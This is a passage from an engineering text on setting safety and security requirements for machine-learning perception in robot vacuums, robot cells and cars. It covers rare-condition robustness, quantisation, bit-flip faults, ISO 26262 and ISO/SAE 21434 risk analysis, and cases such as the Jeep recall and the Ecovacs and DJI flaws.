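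Mahin and colleagues call a detector highly robust if it keeps at least 90% of its clear-weather score. This is useful for comparing detectors but would be a bad requirement, because a detector that falls from 0.50 to 0.45 qualifies even though it was already poor in clear weather. The requirement should state the performance needed in fog.

Taylor and colleagues looked at misses and false alarms separately. They set an existing detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. A separate threshold for each condition brought misses below 20% in fog, rain, snow and sand, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects with a threshold suited to clear days, and restoring the 20% limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for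 a car to use the output directly. A robustness requirement therefore has to limit both misses and false alarms, because a supplier could meet a limit on misses alone by lowering the threshold.

Indoor conditions can be just as hard. Kurzidem and colleagues tested person detection around a robot arm on 2,520 frames chosen to include difficult cases. Of 7,532 people, the model missed 1,897, or 25%. They calculate that nine consecutive frames would be enough to meet PL b, because 0.25⁹ is below its hourly limit of 10⁻⁵. They add that this holds only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely when a worker is hidden behind a box.

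The calculation also compares a probability per encounter with a limit per hour, a weakness they do not mention. With six people entering every hour, the result would be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, more than twice the limit, even if the errors were independent.

### When a condition is rare enough to leave out

No team can test every condition, so it has to decide which to ignore. Let *q* be the share of encounters that happen in a condition and *m* the miss rate there. The condition then adds *q* × *m* to the overall miss rate. If nobody has tested the model in that condition, the cautious assumption is that it always fails there (*m* = 1), as Kläs and colleagues assumed for foreign stop signs. The team can then ignore the condition only if *q* is a small part of the tolerable miss rate.

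The more severe the harm, the lower its tolerable rate, and the rarer a condition must be to be left untested. In the following table, one untested condition may contribute at most a tenth of the tolerable rate. The tolerable rates for the robot cell and the car come from earlier examples, and the other figures are invented.

| | Tolerable misses | Limit for an untested condition | Condition | Can the team ignore it? |
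|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum and a cable | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Black cable on a black carpet, 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
| Robot cell and a worker | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 1.2 billion | Fire suit, once a year or 1 in 12,000 entries | No, 100,000 times too common |
| Car and a stationary vehicle | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million | Dense fog, 1 in 2,000 | No, 10,000 times too common |

For the robot cell and the car, almost any condition an engineer can name will be too common to ignore. The team can instead set a separate limit for each condition. If misses in dense fog are allowed in 1 of every 20 million encounters overall, and dense fog occurs in 1 encounter in 2,000, the car may miss 1 stationary vehicle in 10,000 in such fog. Hawkins's single score for all conditions is simpler, but it requires the same performance in rare fog as in everyday rain.

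Another option is not to run the product under such conditions. A factory can lock the robot before anyone enters in a fire suit, and a car can disable self-driving in dense fog. This works only if the product detects the condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone and could not reliably identify fog. Even if a car recognised dense fog 99% of the time, it would drive itself through the fog in 1 encounter in 200,000, which is 100 times too often. It would need another source of information, such as a visibility sensor, or a fallback that does not depend on the camera.

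A model often does not fail every time in an unfamiliar condition, so some engineers would object that these limits are unreasonably strict. If the detector finds most vehicles in even a small test, such as a few hundred images of dense fog, the team can replace the assumed miss rate of 1 with a cautious estimate from the test. In the car example, this might gain a factor of five or ten, which is far short of 10,000.

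Rarity is a poor reason to leave out a group of people. Drivers meet dense fog only occasionally, so the added risk is spread over everyone. Wheelchair users may account for only 1 encounter in 1,000, but if the detector fails to recognise them, they bear the whole risk at every crossing, however good the average is. Gauerhof and colleagues found that their dataset lacked people with disabilities and people with different skin colours. The team should set a maximum miss rate for each such group and collect enough images to check it.

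## Requirements that come from the hardware

Teams usually develop a model on a workstation, but the product runs a smaller version of it on a different chip. The move can change the model's answers and its speed, and the chip can develop faults. A team therefore also needs requirements on the deployed version, the chip's failure rate and the time each answer takes.

### How quantisation changes a model

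A network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally take up 32 bits each. Eight-bit quantisation replaces each weight with an integer from −128 to 127, and a group of weights shares one scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.635, dividing it by 127 gives a scale of 0.005. A weight of 0.2137 then becomes 43, the nearest whole number of steps, and the chip treats it as 43 × 0.005 = 0.215.

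| | Scale | Stored integer | Weight in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, largest weight 0.635 | 0.005 | 43 | 0.215 | 0.6% |
| 8 bits, largest weight 6.35 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.200 | 6% |
| 4 bits, largest weight 0.635 | 0.091 | 2 | 0.181 | 15% |

One unusually large weight makes the quantization steps coarser for all the other weights in its group. The same happens to the values the network computes for each image. Their scale often comes from a small set of sample images.

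In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) converted five sizes of the detector YOLO12 to 8 bits. On clean images the detectors lost 2.7 to 7.2 points of mAP, and the smallest lost the most, falling from 40.5 to 33.3. Sixteen-bit versions lost almost nothing. They were also slightly faster than the 8-bit versions at every size, although Karimov and colleagues credit 8 bits with the greatest speed. The timings come from a desktop graphics card, so 8 bits could be faster on an embedded chip. A team whose model fits in 16 bits should still try that first.

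Quantisation can also reduce robustness. With light noise in the images, the second-largest detector lost 18.4% of its clean score at 8 bits, compared with 12.0% at 32 bits. Blur affected both versions about equally in four of the five detector sizes. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) stored an image classifier's weights in 4 bits. The classifier lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images but 5.6 points under a severe change in contrast, the worst case reported. Another classifier in the paper lost hardly any accuracy, but its file had shrunk by only 7%, so that result is weak evidence that quantisation is harmless.

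Shrinking a model can reduce performance on rare classes more than the average shows. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) shrank a model that recognises 120 plant conditions, and its overall accuracy fell from 98.51% to 98.46%. For conditions with fewer than 100 training images, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 2.6 points. Nearly all of the average loss came from switching to a smaller network, and quantising to 8 bits changed almost nothing. A check on rare classes therefore has to compare the final model with the original, not just the versions before and after quantisation.

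The largest loss of accuracy was in a transformer, a newer type of network, in Shin (2026), *Is INT8 Portable?*. At 8 bits, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 42.1 to 24.0, and its score for small objects fell by 77% to 85%. In a street scene, small objects include distant pedestrians, whom the car most needs to detect early.

### Why the team has to test on the target chip

The same quantised file can give different answers on different chips. Shin ran one file of an image classifier on 1,000 images on several processors. At 32 bits, every pair of processors he compared agreed on all 1,000. At 8 bits, two processors with the same integer routines still agreed on every image, but pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. The processors add up the integer products exactly, but differ in how they rescale and round the sums. Average accuracy hardly changed,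 because roughly as many answers became right as became wrong.

*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) claims that 8-bit models avoid such differences on ARM processors, which most embedded devices use. Two of Shin's ARM processors agreed completely, but a third, which lacks an instruction for fast integer arithmetic, disagreed with one of them on 35 images. A manufacturer should check that its own processors agree before relying on this.

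A much worse failure occurred on a Qualcomm accelerator, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% because the chip ignored the scales in the file. The model still compiled and ran without an error message. Qualcomm's own quantisation tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. The compiler for a DEEPX accelerator rejected the same kind of file, which is safer because nobody can ship a model that does not compile.

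Simulating quantisation on a workstation is still useful during development. In *AERIAL* (2026), two models that classify brain signals ran on an embedded board with accuracy within one percentage point of the simulation. But a small change can matter when a requirement has little margin. Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images. Suppose it misses 10% on the workstation and conversion adds 3 percentage points. Even if the images are independent, it will then overlook 2.7 signs in 10,000 instead of 0.5, which is more than the 2 its target allows.

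The accuracy and robustness requirements should therefore apply to the exact file in the product, tested on the production chip with the product's own image preparation. When Shin changed how a program resized and cropped the images, accuracy fell by 1.07 points, about nine times the loss from quantisation. A new compiler or a replacement chip means repeating the tests. That need not take long, since a device that processes ten images a second can run Pai's 26,393 test images in 44 minutes.

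### How one flipped bit changes a weight

The chip stores the weight from the first example as 43, which is 00101011 in binary. The effect of a random fault depends on which of the eight bits it flips:

| Flipped bit | Stored integer | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0.215 |
| Lowest | 42 | 0.210 |
| Second-highest | 107 | 0.535 |
| Highest, which sets the sign | −85 | −0.425 |

A 32-bit floating-point weight can change far more, because some of its bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.2137 into about 7 × 10³⁷, which can outweigh every other value in the calculation. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs very few. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) cites experiments in which one flip ruined a floating-point network and about 13 ruined an integer one.

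Some weights also matter more than others. *SANAI* (2026) estimates that in one small image classifier, the potential damage is concentrated in the top 1% of weights. Protecting the layers that contain them, about a quarter of the model, worked as well as protecting more. However, the simulated faults hit only the protected layers, so the experiment does not show what faults elsewhere would do.

### Fault-injection experiments

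Engineers measure how often a bit flip changes a model's answer by injecting faults and comparing the output with a fault-free run. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), an early study, simulated four image classifiers on specialised chips called accelerators. In one example, a single flip caused a truck to be classified as a bird. The study projected that an unprotected accelerator could exceed the automotive limit for random failures by orders of magnitude.

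*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), describes how the team injected 3,000 random bit flips into each hardware component, one per run, and counted how often the top answer changed. In one classifier, 1.62% of flips changed the top answer with 32-bit numbers and 0.28% with 16-bit numbers, which have a smaller range. Flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the changes. In later studies of 8-bit classifiers, between 0.15% and 0.8% of flips changed the answer.

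Even these low percentages can exceed a safety limit. Suppose that once every 100,000 hours, radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds a model, and that 0.3% of these flips cause a dangerous error. Dangerous errors then occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, three times the limit for a whole chip at ASIL D.

Even this may be too optimistic for stored weights. A flipped weight stays in memory and affects every image until the device reloads the model, whereas a flip in a calculation affects only one image, an error that a rule requiring several detections can tolerate. *Ares*, an earlier fault-injection study, found that networks tolerated faults in their intermediate values up to 50 times better than faults in their weights.

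Testing every bit takes too long for most models, so recent work tries to choose more carefully which faults to inject. *TreeFI* (2026) considers the values of the weights when choosing, and cut a test of a very small network from 753,050 injections to 79,426, reducing the time from about 14.5 hours to 1.5. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) notes that testing a chip in a particle beam represents real conditions more accurately than simulation does, but shows engineers little of how an error spreads inside the chip.

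### The ISO 26262 hardware targets

ISO 26262 sets three targets for random hardware faults. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal on their own, because they are harmless or a safeguard catches them. The latent fault metric concerns faults that do no harm until a second one occurs, such as a broken memory checker that nobody notices until the memory fails. The third target limits dangerous failures per hour.

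| | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Dangerous hardware failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | No target | No target | No target |
| ASIL B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| ASIL D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

The latent-fault figures match those in the online guide *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, and the hourly rates match those on the engineering blog Systems Synapse. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, makers must meet an hourly target at ASIL C and D, though the standard offers another method.

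A chip can meet one safety target and miss another. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates 3.67 dangerous failures per billion hours for its TCAN1167-Q1 chip, well under the ASIL D limit of 10. But its single-point fault metric is 80.75%, below even the target for ASIL B. The targets apply to the whole system that serves a safety goal, so a car maker can still use the chip if other parts catch its faults.

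None of these figures includes the model's own errors. A detector that misses every pedestrian in a wheelchair could run on hardware that meets all the ASIL D targets. The targets also leave out software faults and attacks.

### When a correct answer comes too late

A product can respond only as fast as its model, so the deadline for an answer follows from the distance available. If a car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* and first has a clear view of a pedestrian at distance *d*, the time left before it must start braking is:

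*t* = (*d* − *v*² / 2*a*) / *v*

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car must start slowing within 8 metres, or 0.57 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, 0.37 seconds remain for the camera, the detector and any confirmation over several images. At 60 km/h, the car would have to start slowing within 0.16 seconds, which is less than the brakes need to respond. No model could be fast enough, so the car would have to drive more slowly or detect pedestrians from further away.

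For one accelerator, Shin found that the compiler avoided the transformer's loss of accuracy by leaving most of the network at 32 bits on a slower processor, where each image took 1.04 seconds. In the 50 km/h example, a car with this detector would still hit the pedestrian at about 44 km/h even if it recognised him in the first image, so a safety test should count that detection as a miss.

The same calculation applies to the robot cell. If a worker enters the camera's view 1.2 metres outside the arm's reach and walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, he is within reach in 0.75 seconds. An arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop leaves 0.45 seconds for detection.

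The deadline applies to the slowest answer, and engineers call the time it takes the worst-case execution time. Suppose a detector overlooks one person in 10,000 but answers too late for one in 1,000. The car then fails to respond in time to about 11 people in 10,000, about 10 of them because the answer was late. Shin's measurements are mostly medians from single runs. They are useful for comparing chips but cannot show that a product always meets its deadline.

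A neural network does roughly the same arithmetic for every image, so its timing is easier to predict than much ordinary software's. Timing still varies because other programs compete for memory, chips slow down when hot, and sorting overlapping detections takes longer in a crowded street. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the running time from the program and the chip's design, but on complex chips that limit may be too high to be useful. Measuring the maximum is easier but may miss the worst combination of conditions. The team should therefore test under full load and at high temperature, add a margin, and fit a watchdog, a timer that triggers the safe state if no answer arrives in time.

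Engineers cannot assume that quantisation will help them meet the deadline. It cut the time Shin's classifier took per image from 145 to 79 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, but raised it from 680 to 1,123 milliseconds on the ARM processor without fast integer arithmetic. Moving data can also take longer than computing. On the DEEPX accelerator, a detector needed slightly less computing time per image than a classifier but processed only one twenty-sixth as many images per second, because it had to send much more output over a slow link.

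### Matching protection to consequence

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it correct a single flipped bit and usually detect two. A common design adds 8 bits to every 64, or 12.5%. Error correction protects stored weights but not the calculation. According to *Robust AI*, error correction takes 12% to 25% more memory bandwidth, and redundant processing takes two to three times the energy.

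Range checks add less overhead. Li and colleagues recorded the normal range of values in each layer, added a 10% margin and flagged anything outside it. This caught 92.5% of the bit flips that would have changed the answer. A later version, Ranger, limits abnormal values instead of only reporting them. It made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient, with negligible slowdown. Such checks work best with floating-point numbers. An 8-bit value cannot grow very large, so a harmful flip may stay within the normal range.

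Chip designers can also strengthen the circuits that hold values during a calculation. Li and colleagues estimate that giving the most sensitive bits the strongest protection would cut these circuits' failure rate by a factor of 100 and make them about 20% larger.

Running the model twice on one processor catches a passing fault in the calculation but not a flipped weight, because both runs would use it. It also doubles the processing time. If the robot-cell camera needs three images at 100 milliseconds each, repeating every run takes 600 milliseconds and misses the 450-millisecond deadline. A second identical processor with its own memory avoids both problems. If the processors use different integer routines, however, a strict comparison could raise frequent alarms. At Shin's disagreement rate of about 4%, a camera processing ten images a second would trigger 24 alarms a minute.

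The following choices and power figures are illustrative:

| | Protection | Extra memory | Extra time | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Checksum of the model at start-up, watchdog | A few bytes | Under a second per start | Almost none |
| Robot-cell camera | Error correction, second identical processor, watchdog | 12.5%, plus a second copy of everything | A few milliseconds per image | 10 watts |
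| Car without an attentive driver | As in the robot cell, plus range checks and a fallback | As in the robot cell, plus the fallback's own memory | A few milliseconds per image | 100 watts, plus the fallback |

A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole file, and it changes if any bit in the file changes. If the checksum is wrong, the vacuum can reload the model from a backup copy. A second 2-watt processor would drain the battery of a 40-watt vacuum about 5% faster, which is hard to justify when a failure would only bump someone's foot. The factory runs on mains power, so another 10 watts would make little difference. In an electric car that uses 7.5 kilowatts in town, the second processor would reduce range by a little over 1%. The car also needs a fallback that can drive it to a safe place if its two processors disagree.

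Some engineers would rather spend money on improving the model than on protecting the hardware, since most bit flips do no harm. Suppose a very good detector overlooks one worker in 10 million, and workers enter the robot cell six times an hour. The detector then fails at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 20 times the rate from bit flips in the earlier example, so halving its misses would prevent far more accidents than eliminating the flips. This is a good argument against triplicating every circuit, but error-correcting memory is still worthwhile because it costs little and prevents a single flip from disabling the detector for weeks.

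## Security requirements from the harm an attack could do

Error-correcting memory works well against cosmic rays because the rays strike at random. Attackers choose what to target and when, so a team needs another way to decide how much protection a product should have.

### Why attacks do not fit into a failure budget

Most random faults happen when they can do no harm. Suppose workers enter the robot cell six times an hour for 20 seconds each time, so that someone is inside for two minutes of every hour. A random fault that briefly disables the camera then has about a 1 in 30 chance of happening while a worker is inside. An intruder who can see the camera's images can wait until a worker enters before disabling it, which makes the same brief outage about 30 times as dangerous.

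Car makers' hazard grades can also be too low when someone attacks the car. In BMW's example, a stationary car partly blocking the lane gets only ASIL B, because drivers seldom meet one (exposure class E2). But an attacker who can switch off the detector can wait until the target car approaches a stationary car, or park one in its lane. With exposure raised to E4, the same hazard gets ASIL D.

An attacker can also use one flaw against every vacuum with the same software in a single night. A guessed attack rate can help a team rank its priorities, as in the robot cell, but no test before launch can confirm it. The team can more reliably judge how much harm an attack would do and how much effort it would take. The harm deserves more weight, because the effort required can fall suddenly when somebody publishes a tool.

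### Threat analysis for cars

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, sets out how to analyse security risk, and UN Regulation 155 legally requires car makers in many countries to do such an analysis. The standard defines risk as a combination of attack feasibility and impact and does not prescribe any particular technology, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*.

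The team first lists the assets, such as the detector's weights, the camera images and the brake commands. For each asset, it writes a damage scenario describing the harm that would follow if someone read, changed or blocked it. The team then rates the impact of that harm, traces the steps an attacker would have to take, and rates how feasible those steps are.

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how analysts rate the impact of an attack. They consider harm to road users in four categories (safety, finance, operation and privacy) and rate each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety rating comes from ISO 26262, so a likely death is rated severe. Privacy is rated separately, so a stranger watching through a cabin camera also counts as harm. The manufacturer's losses do not count unless the team justifies an extra category.

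For feasibility, one method in the standard adds up points for the attacker's effort:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
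| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The team then looks up a risk value from 1 to 5. Companies may define their own table, but the standard gives this example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
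| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Impact counts for slightly more than feasibility here. A negligible harm always gets the lowest value and a severe harm always gets a higher one, however easy or difficult the attack is.

Finally, the team decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping a feature, reduce it with protective measures, share it (for instance through insurance), or retain it and record why.

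### Attacks on the model and requirements against them

The trained model adds some attack paths that ordinary software does not have:

| Attack | Effect | Main requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | The model misreads something in front of the camera | Tests with crafted inputs, and a second source of information | An attacker finds a new pattern |
| Tampered training data | The model works normally except on inputs the attacker chose | A record of where all data came from, and tests before release | Nobody tests the chosen input |
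| Tampered update | The device runs the attacker's model | Signed updates and secure start-up | Someone steals the signing key |
| Copied model | A rival can use it, and an attacker can practise on it in private | Encryption tied to each device | An attacker practises on a device he bought |
| Disturbed hardware | The model's numbers change, or the chip skips a security check | Memory protection and repeated checks | The disturbance affects both checks |
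| Hijacked sensor | False or old images reach the model | Authenticated images, compared with other sensors | The attacker changes the readings too slowly to notice |

The maker signs an update by using a secret key to calculate a signature from the file, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. The checksum suggested earlier for the vacuum catches accidental bit flips but does not stop a forger, who can calculate a new one. With secure start-up, code that nobody can alter checks the next program before running it, so a forged program written directly into the device's storage will not run. The device should also refuse old versions, because an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

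In guidance on AI at the network edge that took effect in July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends signing configuration files as well as models. In one of its examples, an attacker raises the trigger of a pressure alarm from 150 to 500 psi. Similarly, an attacker can stop a robot-cell camera from detecting people by raising the person detector's confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.99, without changing the model.

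Signatures do not help if somebody tampered with the training data, because the maker will then sign the model trained on that data. They also do not protect against a hijacked sensor, which an intruder could use to replay images of an empty robot cell while a worker is inside. To prevent this, the camera can add a counter and an authentication code to each image so that the computer rejects old or forged ones. Comparing sensors also helps, but the Canadian Centre warns that an attacker can skew a combined estimate with small, steady errors that trigger no obvious alarm. The comparison needs a limit on slow drift as well as on sudden jumps.

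The most important requirement for anything that can injure people is isolation. The Canadian Centre advises operators to work out the worst outcome at each point where AI controls physical equipment and confirm that there is a safe fallback that does not depend on the AI. If there is none, it advises adding an independent safeguard, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring closes. An emergency stop button wired directly to a robot's power still works if an intruder controls every computer in the factory, but it cannot replace a camera that detects people automatically.

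### The robot vacuum

The vehicle method also works for a vacuum if analysts consider the people in the home instead of road users. The ratings here are illustrative:

| Damage scenario | Worst impact | Points | Feasibility | Risk value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger watches the household through the maker's server | Privacy, severe | 4 | High | 5 | Reduce: the server checks ownership on every request |
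| A forged update sends out images | Privacy, severe | 17 | Medium | 4 | Reduce: signed updates |
| A pattern on a rug hides a cable | Operation, negligible | 11 | High | 1 | Retain |

The 4 points in the top row are based on a proficient attacker who needs up to a week and only standard equipment. The DJI case suggests that this is realistic. According to DroneXL (2026), the server that passed messages between the vacuums and the app did not restrict which messages a logged-in customer could read. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* adds that the encryption of communications was intact. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server, but it does not prevent the server from sending them to the wrong customer.

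A requirement for encrypted communication would therefore have missed the flaw. A better requirement is that no account can reach another owner's vacuum. A basic test needs only two vacuums and two accounts. The maker can also limit the harm from flaws it hasn't found. If the vacuum processes its images on board and has no live video feature, a server flaw cannot expose live video. A light wired to the camera's power supply would at least show the owner that the camera is on.

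The Ecovacs intrusions of 2024 affected fewer homes, as far as anyone knows. The AI Incident Database lists three, in Minnesota and Los Angeles on 24 May and in El Paso on 29 May. Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets* reports that the total is unknown. Researchers had previously shown that attackers could bypass the camera's four-digit PIN because only the app checked it, not the server or the vacuum. An attacker using a different program would never have to enter the PIN, so a longer one would not have helped.

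It is not certain that the intruders used this flaw. Ecovacs said in a statement quoted by the Deccan Herald that it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained users' passwords by breaching its systems. But the company responded poorly when researchers reported that they could take over its vacuums by Bluetooth. According to Global News, it at first declined to fix the flaws and told users not to worry excessively. The Bluetooth attack works from up to 450 feet (about 140 metres) away, according to TechSpot, so it is harder to repeat in thousands of homes than an attack through a server, but it is almost as serious for a family with a hostile neighbour.

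The malicious updates mentioned earlier were possible because several Ecovacs base stations did not check updates. CISA scored the flaw at 8.6 out of 10 but knew of no attacks using it. By July 2025, Ecovacs had released fixes for all affected devices.

### The car and the 2015 Jeep recall

For a car without an attentive driver, the same method gives a questionable result:

| Damage scenario | Worst impact | Points | Feasibility | Risk value |
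|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crafted sticker hides a stop sign from the detector | Safety, severe | 14 | Medium | 4 |
| An intruder controls the brakes through the radio | Safety, severe | 25 or more | Very low | 2 |
| A forged update blinds the detector | Safety, severe | 25 or more | Very low | 2 |

The sticker gets the highest risk value, although it works at only one junction and a forged update could blind a million cars. The impact scale cannot reflect this difference because it has nothing above "severe", so one death and a hundred deaths get the same rating. The points measure the effort of the first attack, but once someone has written the code, the next attacker may need only some proficiency, a day and a laptop. That repeat attack would score 3 points, which raises the update's risk value from 2 to 5.

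The Jeep case of 2015 illustrates both problems. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) reports that researchers remotely affected the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition of a Fiat Chrysler vehicle. They got in through the vehicle's internet-connected radio. The attack involved no trained model, but an intruder who can command the brakes does not need to deceive a detector.

Fiat Chrysler's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (NHTSA, 2017), states that the attack required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. If "a long time" means more than six months, the points for time and one expert alone add up to 25, so feasibility would be very low and the risk value would be 2. The company did not concede that the flaw was a legal defect, but it still recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, all potentially open to the same attack.

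On 22 July 2015, the mobile network closed the port that the radio had left open, which ended the long-range risk at once. Repairing the vehicles took much longer, since owners had to install the update from a USB drive or visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows 38% of vehicles remedied in the first report, from October 2015, 68% in January 2016 and 99% in July 2017. A car maker should therefore require a way to block an attack across the whole fleet within hours, and signed updates that can follow within days. It should also require a safeguard that stops the radio from sending commands to the brakes, such as a gateway between them that passes only a short list of harmless messages.

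ISO/SAE 21434 requires makers to keep watching for new threats after launch and to reassess the risk, so a team that learned of the Jeep attack would have raised the risk value. But by then the cars would have been on the road, where a missing gateway is much harder to add than a software fix. The team should rate attack feasibility twice during design, once for the first attacker and once for someone with a copy of the first attacker's tools, and use the second rating whenever one method could reach many vehicles.

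Benyahya, Collen and colleagues also argue in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing threat analysis methods fall short for highly automated cars because they were designed for conventional ones. One obvious difference is that a driverless car has nobody on board who might notice an attack and brake.

The standard also has cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how rigorous the security work must be, much as an ASIL does for safety. *Implementation of Automotive Cybersecurity Assurance Level* (2026) describes four levels, which the team assigns in the concept phase. A draft companion specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, reduces them to basic, intermediate and advanced, according to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025). The draft also introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the rating a component should have once its protections are in place. For example,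 a car maker could require that forging an update have very low feasibility even for someone who has taken an identical car apart. Such a target is the closest security equivalent of a tolerable failure rate, though the draft includes it for information only. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected publication in early 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) still lists a draft dated July.

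### Standards for factories and homes

IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker it should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
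| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

A factory divides its equipment into zones and chooses a target security level for each. The consequences of an attack influence that choice, but the level does not show them. For example, level 2 could apply both to a camera that sorts brackets and to one that protects workers. The scale also fits some attackers badly, such as a resentful maintenance technician with level 3 skills and a level 1 budget.

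The factory can set different levels for different kinds of protection within a zone. For the robot-cell camera, it might choose level 3 for integrity, to keep attackers from changing the model, and level 1 for confidentiality, because pictures of an empty cell are worth little. A home vacuum would need strong confidentiality instead. The draft standard *oSIST prEN ISO 24882:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026) is closer to the car makers' method, because it has machinery makers assess how a threat would affect safety, functionality and data integrity.

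ETSI EN 303 645 sets a security baseline for connected consumer products. It doesn't grade requirements by attacker or harm, so the same baseline applies to a light bulb and a vacuum with a camera. For example, it bans universal default passwords and calls for secure updates and a way for researchers to report flaws. A baseline suits makers who would never carry out a threat analysis, and buyers can understand it. But this one is too low for a camera that moves around a bedroom, and it concentrates on the device, whereas the DJI flaw was on a server. Makers should treat it as a minimum and add requirements for the worst damage scenarios. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make a risk assessment compulsory for most connected products.

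The Canadian Centre offers a shorter exercise for organisations that use such devices. The organisation picks one device and asks what the device decides by itself, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or someone compromises it, and what fallback exists. A factory could answer these questions for a robot cell in an afternoon. It would not get a risk value, but it would find out if workers' only protection from the robot arm was a camera with a shared password.

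### Laboratory attacks and attacks in the field

Researchers have repeatedly used stickers and printed patterns to make vision models misread signs or overlook people, in laboratories and on test roads. The Canadian Centre lists such patterns as a weakness of computer vision because they work without hacking into the system. Confirming a detection over several images gives little protection, since the pattern appears in every image. Under Pai's rule, which requires six detections in 12 images, a pattern that hid a No Entry sign in only 60% of images would cause the system to miss the sign on about 67% of approaches, even if the misses were independent.

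In the Jeep, Ecovacs and DJI cases, however, weak servers, unprotected radios and missing checks gave access without anyone having to deceive a model. These routes took less effort and gave access to far more. Sceptics add that a vandal who wants to cause a crash can remove the stop sign, which takes no expertise and endangers human drivers as well. They have a good case for securing accounts, updates and internal connections first.

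The lack of known attacks on vision models in use is weaker evidence than it seems, because a crafted pattern that makes a car miss a pedestrian leaves much the same log as an ordinary miss. Complaints are also unreliable. NHTSA examined 30 reports from owners of the recalled Fiat Chrysler vehicles who believed or suspected that hacking had caused a theft or odd behaviour. It could not confirm hacking in any of them, and 26 had arrived after a magazine article about the researchers' attack. Road crews and drivers may also overlook a sticker that affects only a machine, though they will notice a missing stop sign.

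The Jeep recall shows that a demonstration can justify expensive action before anyone is hurt. The demonstration revealed a way into about 1.4 million vehicles over a mobile network. A sticker that deceives a car's detector is harder to use on a large scale because it has to be in front of each car. However, one design may work on every car with the same detector, and anyone can print more copies.

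The vacuum's maker can ignore crafted patterns because the worst result is a tangled cable. A driverless car needs a requirement against them, even if there is no evidence that anyone has used them, because an attack could kill someone and the materials are cheap. The most dependable measure is a second source of information that the pattern does not affect, such as a map of known stop signs or a radar that detects people. The team can also train the detector on crafted patterns, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and should test it on patterns that its developers have not seen.

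## When requirements conflict: alarm thresholds, monitors and redundancy

Ordinary accuracy conflicts with resistance to crafted patterns, and other requirements conflict too. Reducing misses increases false alarms, and a lock that keeps burglars out may trap residents in a fire. A team can settle some of these conflicts by calculation and often avoid others by changing the design around the model.

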